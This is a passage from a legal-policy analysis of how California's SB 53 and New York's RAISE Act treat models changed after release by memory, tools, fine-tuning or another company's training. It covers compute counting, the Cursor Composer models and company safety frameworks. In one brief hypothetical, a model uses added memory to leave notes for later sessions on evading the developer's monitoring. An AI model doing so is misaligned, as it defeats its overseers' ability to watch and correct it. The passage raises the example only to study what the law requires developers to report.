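| Search index | 10^12, through a 10^9-parameter encoder | 2×10^21 | 1/50,000 |
| Scaffolding code written by the model | 10^9 | 8×10^20 | 1/125,000 |
| Test runs of the scaffolding | 10^11 | 8×10^22 | 1/1,250 |
| Memory written for all users | 2.5×10^13 | 2×10^25 | 1/5 |

Apart from memory, these amounts could push a model over the threshold only if it was already almost exactly there. The search index would do so for a model at 9.9999×10^25 operations, for instance, but no developer is likely to know its total that precisely.

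The table leaves out the operations the finished system performs for its customers. A scaffold that runs a hundred copies of a model on each question uses about a hundred times as much inference as a single copy, but that computing is used to answer the question. It isn't "for" the modification, which was complete once the developer had built and connected the scaffold. Without this limit, ordinary use would count toward the total, and any model with a search tool would eventually become a frontier model if enough people used it.

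### Memory written during use

Memory is the exception because the model goes on creating it for as long as people use the service. Take the model from the previous section that had 4×10^11 active parameters and reached 9.5×10^25 operations by its release. Suppose that after every conversation it rereads the text and saves a short note about the user. Once it has processed 2.5×10^13 tokens in this way, it has used

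2 × (4×10^11) × (2.5×10^13) = 2×10^25 operations.

Counting these would bring the total to 1.15×10^26, making the model a frontier model without any change to its weights. The company with the 3×10^25 model is much further from the threshold. Its model has 3×10^11 weights, so it would have to process about 1.2×10^14 tokens to reach 10^26.

A large service could handle these quantities. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company was processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month across its products and developer services. The 2.5×10^13 tokens in the example are about 5 percent of that. If a service of that size devoted 1 percent of its tokens to memory, it would reach the example's total in a little over five months. The comparison is rough, since Google's figure covers many models, some much smaller than the one in the example, and doesn't separate out the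 tokens used to write memories.

Even under the broad reading, there is reason to hesitate before adding all this compute together, because the notes belong to separate users. If 100 million people account for the 2.5×10^13 tokens, each person's memory took 250,000 tokens, or 2×10^17 operations, and affects only that person's sessions. That looks like 100 million tiny modifications to separate versions of the system. Similarly, the compute spent on one of the ten specialist models in the previous section didn't count toward the others.

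The clause also doesn't make clear which operations are "for" the memory. If a conversation runs to 10,000 tokens and the note to 100, nearly all the computing goes into rereading the conversation. Counting only the note's tokens would reduce the total from 2×10^25 operations to about 2×10^23.

Counting users' notes toward training compute would also cause a problem when users delete them, which they can do at any time. The compute that "was" used to train a model is a fact about the past, so the total presumably can't go down. A model might therefore remain a frontier model because of notes that no longer existed.

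The developer also couldn't tell before training whether the law would apply, because that would depend on how popular the service became. Under SB 53, one aim of any revision to its definitions is to let developers determine early whether they are covered, and this approach would work against that aim.

The broad reading is more plausible for a memory that every session shares. Suppose the same developer runs its 9.5×10^25-operation model on practice problems, processing 10^13 tokens, and saves the lessons in a store that all later sessions can read. This takes 8×10^24 operations and would bring the total to 1.03×10^26. If memory can ever be a material modification, this should be one, because the developer made the change deliberately, did the computing to make it, and gave every user the same altered system.

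On the narrow reading, the total stays at 9.5×10^25 operations because no one has changed the model's weights. If the developer later fine-tuned the model on the saved lessons, the fine-tuning would count on either reading. The 8×10^24 operations that produced the lessons might then count too, as computing used to generate training data.

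## When a different party adds the capability

In the examples so far, the company that trained the model also added the capability. Often, though, one company (A) trains a foundation model and lets others use it, and another (B) trains that model further or builds a product around it. B's product may be much more capable than the model A released. This raises the questions of whether either law applies to B and what A still has to do.

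What happens when a different party adds the capability depends mostly on how the laws define a frontier developer. The California text on AGORA defines one as a person "who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", but only if "the person has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power to train it. New York's definition matches California's.

B therefore has to meet both a training test, based on what B did to a frontier model, and a compute test, based on how many operations B itself used or intends to use. The compute test decides most of the cases below.

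B can meet either test while building on an existing model. If B downloads another company's model and trains it with 1.2×10^26 operations of its own, B is a frontier developer, and it became one on the first day of training if it planned the whole run in advance. Few companies could afford such a run, which would take about 47 days on the cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in the earlier example.

### Fine-tuning another company's frontier model

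Suppose A trains a model with 2×10^26 operations, and B fine-tunes it on medical questions with 10^22. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, about 390 H100 chips would finish B's training in a day, which a medium-sized software company could manage.

A's model was a frontier model before B modified it. B's version is presumably one too, since its weights come from all of A's training plus a little more. B has trained the model in the ordinary sense of the word, so B arguably meets the training test. But B used only one ten-thousandth of the compute that the compute test requires, so it is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

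A's own duties continue. Letting others modify a model counts as deploying it, so A had to publish a transparency report when it released the model to companies like B. A must also report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models".

It's less clear what A must do about B's version. *More on SB 53*, a policy newsletter post written while the bill was pending, raised the same concern as the California Chamber of Commerce about models that outside companies modify. The post warned that the state could fine A for not reporting changes it knew nothing about, and proposed a sentence exempting original developers from new reports in such cases. The enacted law contains no such sentence.

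The worry seems overstated, because a developer must publish the report before or while "deploying" the modified version, and A doesn't deploy a version that B made and released. A would have more reason to worry if it ran B's version on its own computers and sold access to it.

The result would also be different if A had hired B to do the fine-tuning. Under both laws, giving a model to a contractor mainly for development does not count as deployment. A would then release the finished version itself and have to make whatever report that release requires.

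### A frontier model with no frontier developer

Suppose A trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and releases it as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights. B then trains it with another 2×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the result is probably a frontier model, but neither A nor B meets the compute test because neither used enough operations on its own.

If that reading is right, there is a frontier model but no frontier developer. Both laws place their duties on developers, so nobody has to publish a transparency report for this model or tell the state if it causes a disaster. What B did creates no duties for A, which would have duties only if it had trained, or begun to train, another model above the threshold.

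The limit of this gap depends on how many companies share the training and how evenly they split it. Two companies can take a model almost to 2×10^26 operations without either reaching 10^26, but only if they split the work evenly. If B does 85 percent of the training, B reaches 10^26 when the total is about 1.18×10^26, so the gap covers only models between 10^26 and about 1.18×10^26 operations. Three companies that contributed equally could get close to 3×10^26.

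The gap looks more like an oversight than a policy. Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but B could be one of the richest companies in the world. The laws would apply to B if it had done all of the training itself instead of starting with someone else's weights.

### Memory and tools around another company's model

In the third case, B trains nothing. It pays for API access to A's 2×10^26-operation model, which runs on A's computers. B then adds persistent memory, a search engine and a code interpreter.

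A's model is a frontier model both before and after B adds memory. B fails both tests. If a court took the broad view that adding memory is a "material modification", it would still have to find that B had *trained* a frontier model and used 10^26 operations to do it. Even the very large memory store in the previous section took only a fifth of that.

The New York State Senate text might seem to cover B anyway. Under section 1425, the act applies to frontier models "operating" in the state, and a product built on A's model arguably operates it. Section 1428 goes further, letting the state impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in part in New York without a current disclosure statement.

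B would have a strong defence. The penalty is for lacking a statement "as required by this section", and the section requires only large frontier developers to file one. The act never defines a "large frontier model", and the phrase is probably a drafting slip. The state couldn't rely on section 1425 either, because that section limits which models the act covers and doesn't extend the act's duties to anyone else.

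Offering a model to be combined with other software also counts as deployment, so A's transparency report is due when A makes the model available, not each time a customer launches a product.

If B's product causes a catastrophe, A may have to report it, unless the exclusion for harm to which the model didn't materially contribute applies. Suppose B's product, without human supervision, carries out a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. If A's model planned the attack and wrote the code, the exclusion doesn't apply. It would apply if B's own billing software had caused the damage while A's model was drafting emails.

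A might not find out about an incident for some time. California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives it 72 hours from determining that one has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so. Neither law requires B to tell A anything, although A could make this a term of its contract. B can report the incident to the state as a member of the public, but it doesn't have to.

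New York also preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. SB 53 has no matching provision. The New York clause might help A in a dispute over damages, but it doesn't give B any duties under the act.

The fourth case is the same except that A trained its model with only 3×10^25 operations. Neither A's model nor B's product is a frontier model, however well the product performs, so neither makes its developer a frontier developer. California excluded such models deliberately. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists "Excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the amendments to SB 53.

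If A were already a frontier developer because of another model, SB 53 would encourage but not require it to report critical safety incidents involving its smaller foundation models.

California's whistleblower rules are broader because they define catastrophic risk in terms of any *foundation* model. They would therefore protect A's safety staff who reported such a risk from the smaller model. They would not protect B's staff, even if B's additions made the system dangerous.

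### Whether B inherits A's compute

These answers assume that the compute test counts only the operations B used. The counting clause can be read another way, because it includes computing for "the original training run" and for later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" but doesn't specify who must have carried out the original run.

When B fine-tunes A's model, A's model is the preceding foundation model and B is the developer applying the modification, so the compute total for B's version seems to include A's original training run. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to "the technical specifications" in this clause, so perhaps B meets the compute test by using A's model, since all of A's compute would count toward it. A reader raised this in a comment on *More on SB 53*, asking why someone who fine-tunes a model wouldn't have to include the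 original training run.

Inheritance would change the result for both kinds of further training, but not for memory and tools:

| What B does | Is the result a frontier model? | Is B a frontier developer, counting only B's compute? | Is B one if it inherits A's compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a 2×10^26 model with 10^22 operations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adds 2×10^25 operations to a 9×10^25 model | Probably | No | Yes |
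| Adds memory and tools to a 2×10^26 model | Yes, as before | No | No |
| Adds memory and tools to a 3×10^25 model | No | No | No |

As the commenter suggests, it makes sense to count A's training when classifying B's model if that model starts with A's weights. But the compute test concerns what "the person has used", and B used A's weights, not the compute that A used to train them.

Inheritance would also make the words "has used" almost redundant. Anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically meet the compute test, because the model's inherited operations would count. The test could still serve to cover unfinished runs, when only the developer's plans show that the model will cross the threshold. That explains "intends to use", but not why legislators also wrote "has used".

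The practical consequences are worse, because the act would burden the small developers it was meant to spare. Someone who fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model on one chip over a weekend and put it online would be a frontier developer, and would have to report incidents and publish a transparency report. They might not even know this, because A doesn't have to disclose the model's training compute.

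SB 53 has only one compute threshold. An earlier version of SB 1047 set a separate threshold of 3×10^25 operations for fine-tuning, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The EU also has a separate rule for companies that modify other companies' models.

The best argument for inheritance is that it would close the gap in the second case, but it would also cover every fine-tuner in the first case. Counting only B's compute therefore seems a much better reading.

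"The developer" could also be read more narrowly to mean the same company throughout, so that one company's training is never added to another's. The model with 9×10^25 operations from A and 2×10^25 from B would then not be a frontier model. This would hardly matter in practice, since nobody would have duties either way. On all these readings, B's training can't turn A into a frontier developer, which should reassure companies that release open-weight models just below the threshold.

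Short summaries of the law tend to omit the words that matter here. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes a frontier developer as "anyone who has trained or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Read literally, this includes B in the first case, because fine-tuning is training. Latham doesn't draw this conclusion, and it contrasts SB 53's focus on development with Colorado's AI law, which also regulates how companies deploy high-risk systems. Orrick says the total includes modifications "applied to the model" without saying who applies them, so a reader could easily conclude that B's training counts toward A's total.

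*More on SB 53* errs in the other direction when it says that companies fine-tuning someone else's model have no obligations. That is true of almost all of them, but not of a company that uses 10^26 operations of its own. Cooley's advice to check whether fine-tuning or retraining brings a company under New York's law is safer, although for most companies it won't.

### Cursor's Composer models

A second company can contribute a large share of a model's training. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, has done this with an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company.

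The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in environments that imitated real sessions with its product, and updated all of the weights. Both stages are training under any reading of the counting clause.

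Cursor didn't disclose that Composer 2 was built on Kimi when it launched the model, but users worked it out. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was built on the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the company's own share of the compute at 85 percent.

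That is the company's own figure, and it comes without a number of operations. A rough estimate is possible from other details. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took

6 × (3.2×10^10) × (1.55×10^13) ≈ 3×10^24 operations.

Build Fast with AI (2026) describes a chart that attributes 7.5 percent of Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2, another 7.5 percent to K2.5 and the rest to Cursor. If 3×10^24 operations are 7.5 percent, the total is about 4×10^25, of which Cursor contributed about 3.4×10^25. Both sources are company blogs, and Cursor may not measure compute the way the statutes do, so these figures could easily be off by a factor of two.

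On this estimate, Composer 2.5's total training compute is 40 percent of the threshold, so it isn't a frontier model. But if Cursor had done the same training on a base model that took 7×10^25 operations, the total would have been 1.04×10^26, even though neither company would have used 10^26 operations on its own. This is the same as the second case, but with a realistic amount of compute from B.

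The training compute Cursor contributes may also keep growing, because each update to Composer adds to the total. The company says it uses reinforcement learning on real user interactions to release an improved version several times a day.

It's also uncertain whether Composer is a foundation model, which both laws require to be "designed for generality of output". The technical report calls Composer 2 a specialized model for software engineering, but it also lists answering questions and writing plans among the model's uses, and the base model was a general one. If specialization took a model outside the definition, B could remove a model from the laws' scope by training it further.

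The arrangement also involved Fireworks AI, which hosts models for training and inference. Moonshot said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks as part of an authorized commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Neither law specifies whether the owner of the chips or the customer directing the training "uses" the computing power. The customer is the more natural answer, because otherwise a cloud provider might have to add up the training it hosts for other companies.

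Cursor's next project is more likely to exceed the compute threshold. The company said in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the renamed xAI, using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models. If Composer 2.5 took 4×10^25 operations, the new model would take between 4×10^26 and 8×10^26.

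Such a model would be a frontier model, but the total doesn't determine who its frontier developer is. If each company used at least 10^26 operations, both are frontier developers. If Cursor used only 5×10^25, then in California SpaceXAI would be the only frontier developer, unless a court treated the two companies as a single person.

### Affiliates and groups acting in concert

SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, had also agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). Both laws define an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another person. Cursor and SpaceXAI are therefore affiliates once SpaceX controls Cursor.

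If Cursor is a frontier developer, the state adds SpaceX's revenue to Cursor's when applying the $500 million threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention affiliates, so SpaceXAI's compute doesn't automatically count as Cursor's. SpaceX's revenue also can't make Cursor a frontier developer if Cursor doesn't meet the compute test.

This could let a corporate group avoid both laws by dividing up its training. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and passes it to another, which adds 2×10^25. Under a literal reading of the laws, neither subsidiary is a frontier developer, regardless of the parent's revenue. The legislators included affiliates in the revenue test but not the compute test, and the group would argue that this was deliberate.

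California could answer that the parent planned and paid for the whole run, so the parent is the person who used all 1.1×10^26 operations. It could also point to SB 53's instruction that courts read the act liberally. This argument seems fairly strong when one parent directs everything, but it is much weaker when two independent companies each do part of the work.

New York's law is better suited to these cases because section 1420(14) defines "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's AI chapter doesn't define the word. In New York, two subsidiaries carrying out a common plan could together count as one person who used 1.1×10^26 operations. A and B in the second case could also count as one person if they had agreed in advance that B would finish what A started.

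The act doesn't define "acting in concert", but the phrase normally implies deliberate cooperation. A stranger who downloads A's open weights isn't acting in concert with A. SpaceXAI and Cursor, training one model together, look like a clear example of acting in concert. Moonshot and Cursor fall in between, because they had a commercial agreement, but licensing a finished model isn't obviously the same as joining in the next round of training.

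If a group counts as a person, the act doesn't explain whose revenue counts toward the $500 million, or which member has to file the disclosure statement and pay the penalties. Adding the members' revenue together and holding each of them responsible would be sensible, but the state would need to establish this through rules or in court.

If B buys the weights of A's frontier model without buying A itself, and does no further training, neither law makes B a frontier developer, because B has not trained a frontier model. This is true even if B is now the only company running the model. New York's legislators did think about such sales, though, because the state requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owners.

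## What the laws require when a covered model changes after release

A model already above 10^26 operations legally remains a frontier model when memory or tools are added, however anyone counts the operations. But the addition can change the duties of the developer, who may have to publish a new report, repeat its safety tests or tell the state about an accident.

### A new report for a "substantially modified version"

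Both laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Neither law defines that phrase. Most real updates fall somewhere between correcting a typo in a model's instructions, which obviously isn't a substantial modification, and retraining the model until it is twice as good at breaking into computers, which obviously is.

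The phrase needn't mean the same as "material modifications" in the clause that counts training compute. If a developer retrains a model every night, as in the earlier example, each night's 10^22 operations count toward the total, but requiring a new transparency report every morning would be absurd.

Memory, tools and scaffolding are also more likely to count as modifications under the reporting trigger than under the counting clause. The strongest argument for excluding them from the counting clause was that it measures compute used in *training*, and the reporting trigger mentions neither training nor compute. It concerns what the developer is about to release, which a code interpreter can change as much as fine-tuning can. However, the definition of "deploy" lists "modification" of a model separately from its "combination with other software", and a memory store is easy to describe as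 other software, so either reading is arguable.

Both laws leave companies much of the decision about when a modified model requires disclosures. Section 22757.12(a)(6) of the California text, as AGORA reproduces it, requires a large frontier developer's published framework to cover how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". New York has nearly the same requirement. However, California requires a description of how the company "approaches" the subject, while the New York State Senate text requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" it, so a vague description might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

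No official has to approve a company's criteria for a substantial modification. The company could define one by the amount of extra training, in which case adding a memory store would never count, or by test results, in which case it might. But it must follow the framework it publishes. According to LexBlog, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a company's failure to follow its own framework is one of the grounds. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

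Neither law makes the company's criteria conclusive, though. If a framework allowed a developer to double a model's success rate at cyberattacks without a new report, the attorney general could still argue that the model was substantially modified in the ordinary sense and that the developer should have issued one.

Even when a report is due, it may not contain much information about the added capability. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold only has to give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. If such a company adds a tool that makes its model far better at chemistry, the new report could be almost identical to the old one. A large frontier developer must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it did under its framework, their results, the role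 of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. But if the framework doesn't require new tests after a modification, the company may have only the old results to summarise.

### What Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the clearest test for when a changed model needs reassessment. Before a new model's first outside release, the company checks it against "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A later version counts as a substantial modification and needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and if the company believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

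This test does not require the improvement to come from training, but Google DeepMind checks for material changes in capability when it completes a post-training run, meaning a round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after the first large run. It looks at a version's provenance, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run quick versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Adding a memory store involves no post-training run, so it could meet the test without triggering a check. The framework also provides for monitoring after release, which might detect the change later.

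The company accounts for tools mostly in advance. When it tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it tries to supply suitable scaffolding and extra inference, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model. It also sets "alert thresholds" a little below the critical levels, to leave a margin for gains before the next full assessment. If the testers had already given the model a good memory store, switching one on for customers shouldn't add much capability beyond what the tests showed. But the margin may be too small if customers' tools are much better than the testers'.

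The framework also handles gradual change sensibly, because it compares each version with the last one that was fully assessed. Suppose a model's success rate on difficult tasks rises by 2 percentage points a month for ten months after a full assessment. No monthly change looks substantial, but the final version's success rate is 20 points higher than that of the version Google DeepMind assessed. Neither state law specifies which version to use for the comparison.

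*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk's commentary on this version, calls it an improvement but notes that it still depends on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. That is true of the test for substantial modification, since the second half of the test depends on what the company believes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's stated framework for SB 53, and it also covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It gives no test for when a model counts as "substantially modified", the phrase California uses. The closest passage says OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think its basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The examples include further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities, and integrations into OpenAI's own systems that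 materially increase risk.

The example of integrations could easily include memory, a web browser or a code interpreter, but OpenAI limits the passage to models "subject to the EU AI Act". Californians may well benefit anyway, because a company that sells the same model in Europe and the US has little reason to keep two sets of reports. But the passage gives little detail about how OpenAI decides when California requires a new report, and New York's "in detail" wording may require more.

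In another passage, which has no such limit, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests to decide whether a report needs an update, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The passage could cover a change caused by scaffolding, but the word "may" leaves OpenAI free not to test.

OpenAI also considers tools when it first assesses a model. Because scaffolding keeps improving, it treats measured capability as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Some of its risk tiers depend directly on tools. For example, a model reaches the highest tier for cyberattacks if it can use tools to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Better tools could therefore move a model into that tier without any change to its weights.

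Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company's Frontier Compliance Framework is its framework for SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The announcement describes the compliance framework's tiers for judging capabilities, its protections for model weights and its procedures for incidents. It doesn't explain how Anthropic decides that a model has been substantially modified, or whether adding tools can count as a substantial modification. Anthropic has nevertheless proposed a federal law that would require developers to update a model's system card, the technical document published with it, when they substantially modify the model.

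So far, these documents contain one detailed test, which is based on capability but applied mainly after training, and one general passage, which mentions integrations but only for Europe. A customer can't be sure from either whether a new memory feature will lead to a new transparency report.

### Duties that continue without a new version

Other duties apply to an existing frontier model whether or not anyone considers it substantially modified.

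A large frontier developer's framework must explain how the company identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those capabilities and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Neither law sets a date for retesting a model after release. The company must run whatever tests it commits to in its framework, such as one every six months. If it commits only to tests before release, a gain from new scaffolding may go unmeasured until the next model.

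A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. In California, the company can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, in writing. In New York, the responsible office within the Department of Financial Services must agree to any other schedule.

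This duty matters for scaffolding because companies often use their most elaborate agents internally first. Google DeepMind predicts in its framework that any acceleration of AI research will come from models integrated into workflows, not from a model alone. A company that connects an unreleased model to its code and gives it long-term memory hasn't "deployed" it, because the legal definition requires a third party. No transparency report is required, so the summary may be the only notice the state gets. But the duty covers assessments the company has made, and the law doesn't require a new one each time an internal agent gains a tool.

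Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require developers to report it to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These deadlines also apply to incidents that a later addition makes possible. Most kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, but a developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose a model uses newly added memory to leave notes for later sessions on how to avoid the developer's monitoring. If the notes showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report them even though nobody was hurt and the weights hadn't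 changed.

Discovering a dangerous ability does not by itself count as an incident. If engineers connect a model to laboratory software and find that it can now design a dangerous virus, they do not have to file an incident report if nothing else happens. The legislature's findings say incident reports will help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge", but under these definitions the reports will mostly arrive after the harm. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but lawmakers merged that definition into "catastrophic risk", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

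**Public statements.** A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The laws prohibit a company from making false statements, and a capability added after release can make an accurate statement false. Suppose a company writes in March that its model can't carry out a long cyberattack without human help, and its own tests in September show that the model can do so with added memory. If the company repeats the claim in October, it has probably broken the rule. It is less clear whether leaving the March page online also breaks it, because the laws don't expressly require a company to correct a statement that was true when made.

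A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A company that added memory to a model without ever having considered memory in its risk tests would have an obvious reason to revise the framework. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but that period starts when the company changes the framework, not when it changes the model.

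### Combination with other software

Both laws mention software combined with a model in the definition of "deploy" and in an exclusion from "catastrophic risk". Offering a model for combination with other software counts as deployment, so a developer can't avoid a transparency report by arguing that it supplied only a component of someone else's product.

The laws exclude harm involving a model and other software only when the model didn't materially contribute to it. Harm like that in the earlier cyberattack example can therefore still count, even if the model needed other software to cause it.

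The exclusion adds less than it seems, because the main definition already covers only risks to which the developer's model will "materially contribute". It probably serves mainly to reassure developers that they won't be responsible for every failure of a product that contains their model.

Developers still have to consider tools when assessing risk. A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of several listed things in that incident. If a developer knows that customers routinely give its model a web browser and permission to run code, it's foreseeable that someone will use them together. This is even easier to foresee when the developer itself sells both tools.

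Scaffolding can also bring a model's existing abilities within the definition of catastrophic risk. The list includes a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a model can already perform every step of an attack, but a person must approve each one. If the developer, without further training, adds a loop that lets the model continue alone for 12 hours, the risk may become catastrophic in the legal sense.

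The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion covers the risk from a model that uses a search tool to fetch a public chemistry article and then repeats it. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when the model combines 40 articles into a working procedure that none of them contains, because the procedure itself may not be publicly available in substantially similar form.

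### Switching on memory for an unchanged model

Suppose a large frontier developer trains a model with 2×10^26 operations and releases it in March with a full transparency report. In September, after New York's law has taken effect, the developer turns on persistent memory for all customers in both states, so the model can save notes and read them in later sessions. The weights do not change.

| Duty | Effect of switching on memory |
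|---|---|
| Comply with the published framework | Continues to apply |
| Report critical safety incidents | Continues to apply, including to incidents involving memory |
| Make no misleading statements about risk | Continues to apply |
| Review the framework every year | Continues on the usual schedule |
| Publish a new transparency report | Depends on whether this is a "substantially modified version" |
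| Assess catastrophic risk again | Depends on the framework |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Depends on whether staff use the feature and the company has assessed the risk |
| Publish a revised framework within 30 days | Doesn't apply unless the company materially changes the framework |
| Renew New York's disclosure statement | Doesn't apply |

New York's disclosure statement doesn't need renewing because it covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and memory changes none of them.

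Whether the company must publish a new transparency report depends largely on how much memory changes the model's abilities. Suppose that in March the model completed 40 percent of a set of simulated cyberattacks that took several sessions, and the company had set 50 percent as the threshold for a closer look. If customers use memory mainly to store their dietary preferences and the score rises to 41 percent, hardly anyone would call the model substantially modified. If the model can now track stolen passwords and failed attempts, and its score rises to 55 percent, the company's reasons for accepting the risk in March may no longer hold.

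Under Google DeepMind's criteria, the higher score would probably make the new feature a substantial modification. But someone would have to run the test in September, and such tests usually follow a completed post-training run, which hasn't happened here. If the March evaluators had already tested the model with a similar memory store and scored it at 55 percent, the feature wouldn't change the company's assessment.

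Under OpenAI's framework, the higher score would be a reason to update the report on a model subject to the EU AI Act, since memory is an integration that materially increases risk. OpenAI also lists the ability to conduct long, stealthy campaigns as an example of its middle cyber tier, so the score might affect the model's classification. For California, the framework provides only for the optional lighter tests. OpenAI could reasonably publish a new report, but its framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

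If a report is due, the developer must publish it by the day it switches on the memory. The laws don't clearly cover a developer that tests carefully, finds no important change, and learns three weeks after deployment that customers are getting much better results than its testers did. The developer would need to avoid repeating its earlier claims about risk, and its framework might require another assessment, but the laws require a transparency report before or at deployment, not when the developer discovers the capability.

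### Complaints and enforcement

No public complaint or enforcement action appears to concern a modified version of a model. The best-known allegation under SB 53 was about a different promise in OpenAI's framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy. According to Fortune, it said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy,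 but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

A dispute about a substantially modified version could easily take the same form. The attorney general would have to show what the company had promised, and a company with vague criteria would find it easier to argue that it had done what it promised. This gives companies a reason to keep those criteria vague, at least in California, where the law doesn't require them to explain their methods in detail.

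OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in late May and, according to CIO Dive, presented it as a response to SB 53 and the European code. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one document for legal compliance and another for its broader voluntary policy. A promise to retest models after adding tools would therefore be easier to enforce if it appeared in the compliance document. Breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy wouldn't by itself violate the duty to follow the legal framework, but falsely claiming to have kept it could still violate the ban on misleading statements.

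## Wider clauses that were vetoed or removed: SB 1047's derivatives and New York's distillation test

Lawmakers in both states previously wrote wider definitions than the ones now in force. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, explicitly mentioned tools, data and other software. New York's original RAISE Act, which the state repealed in 2026, covered some models trained by distillation, or learning from a larger model.

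Neither clause would have covered the company from the first section, which added memory, search and a code interpreter to a model trained with 3×10^25 operations. But they would have changed the result in several other cases, mostly by giving the original developer more obligations.

### Covered models and their derivatives

SB 1047 applied to "covered models". Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model could become one in two ways:

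- A developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
- A developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a compute cost of more than $10 million.

The bill would have required the developer to estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 30 percent of its peak speed, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million, so a model just over the compute threshold easily passes the cost test. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost about $94 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model.

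The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, identified this problem. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figures. SB 53 has no cost test, so falling prices don't remove models from its coverage.

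The bill also covered four kinds of "covered model derivative":

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
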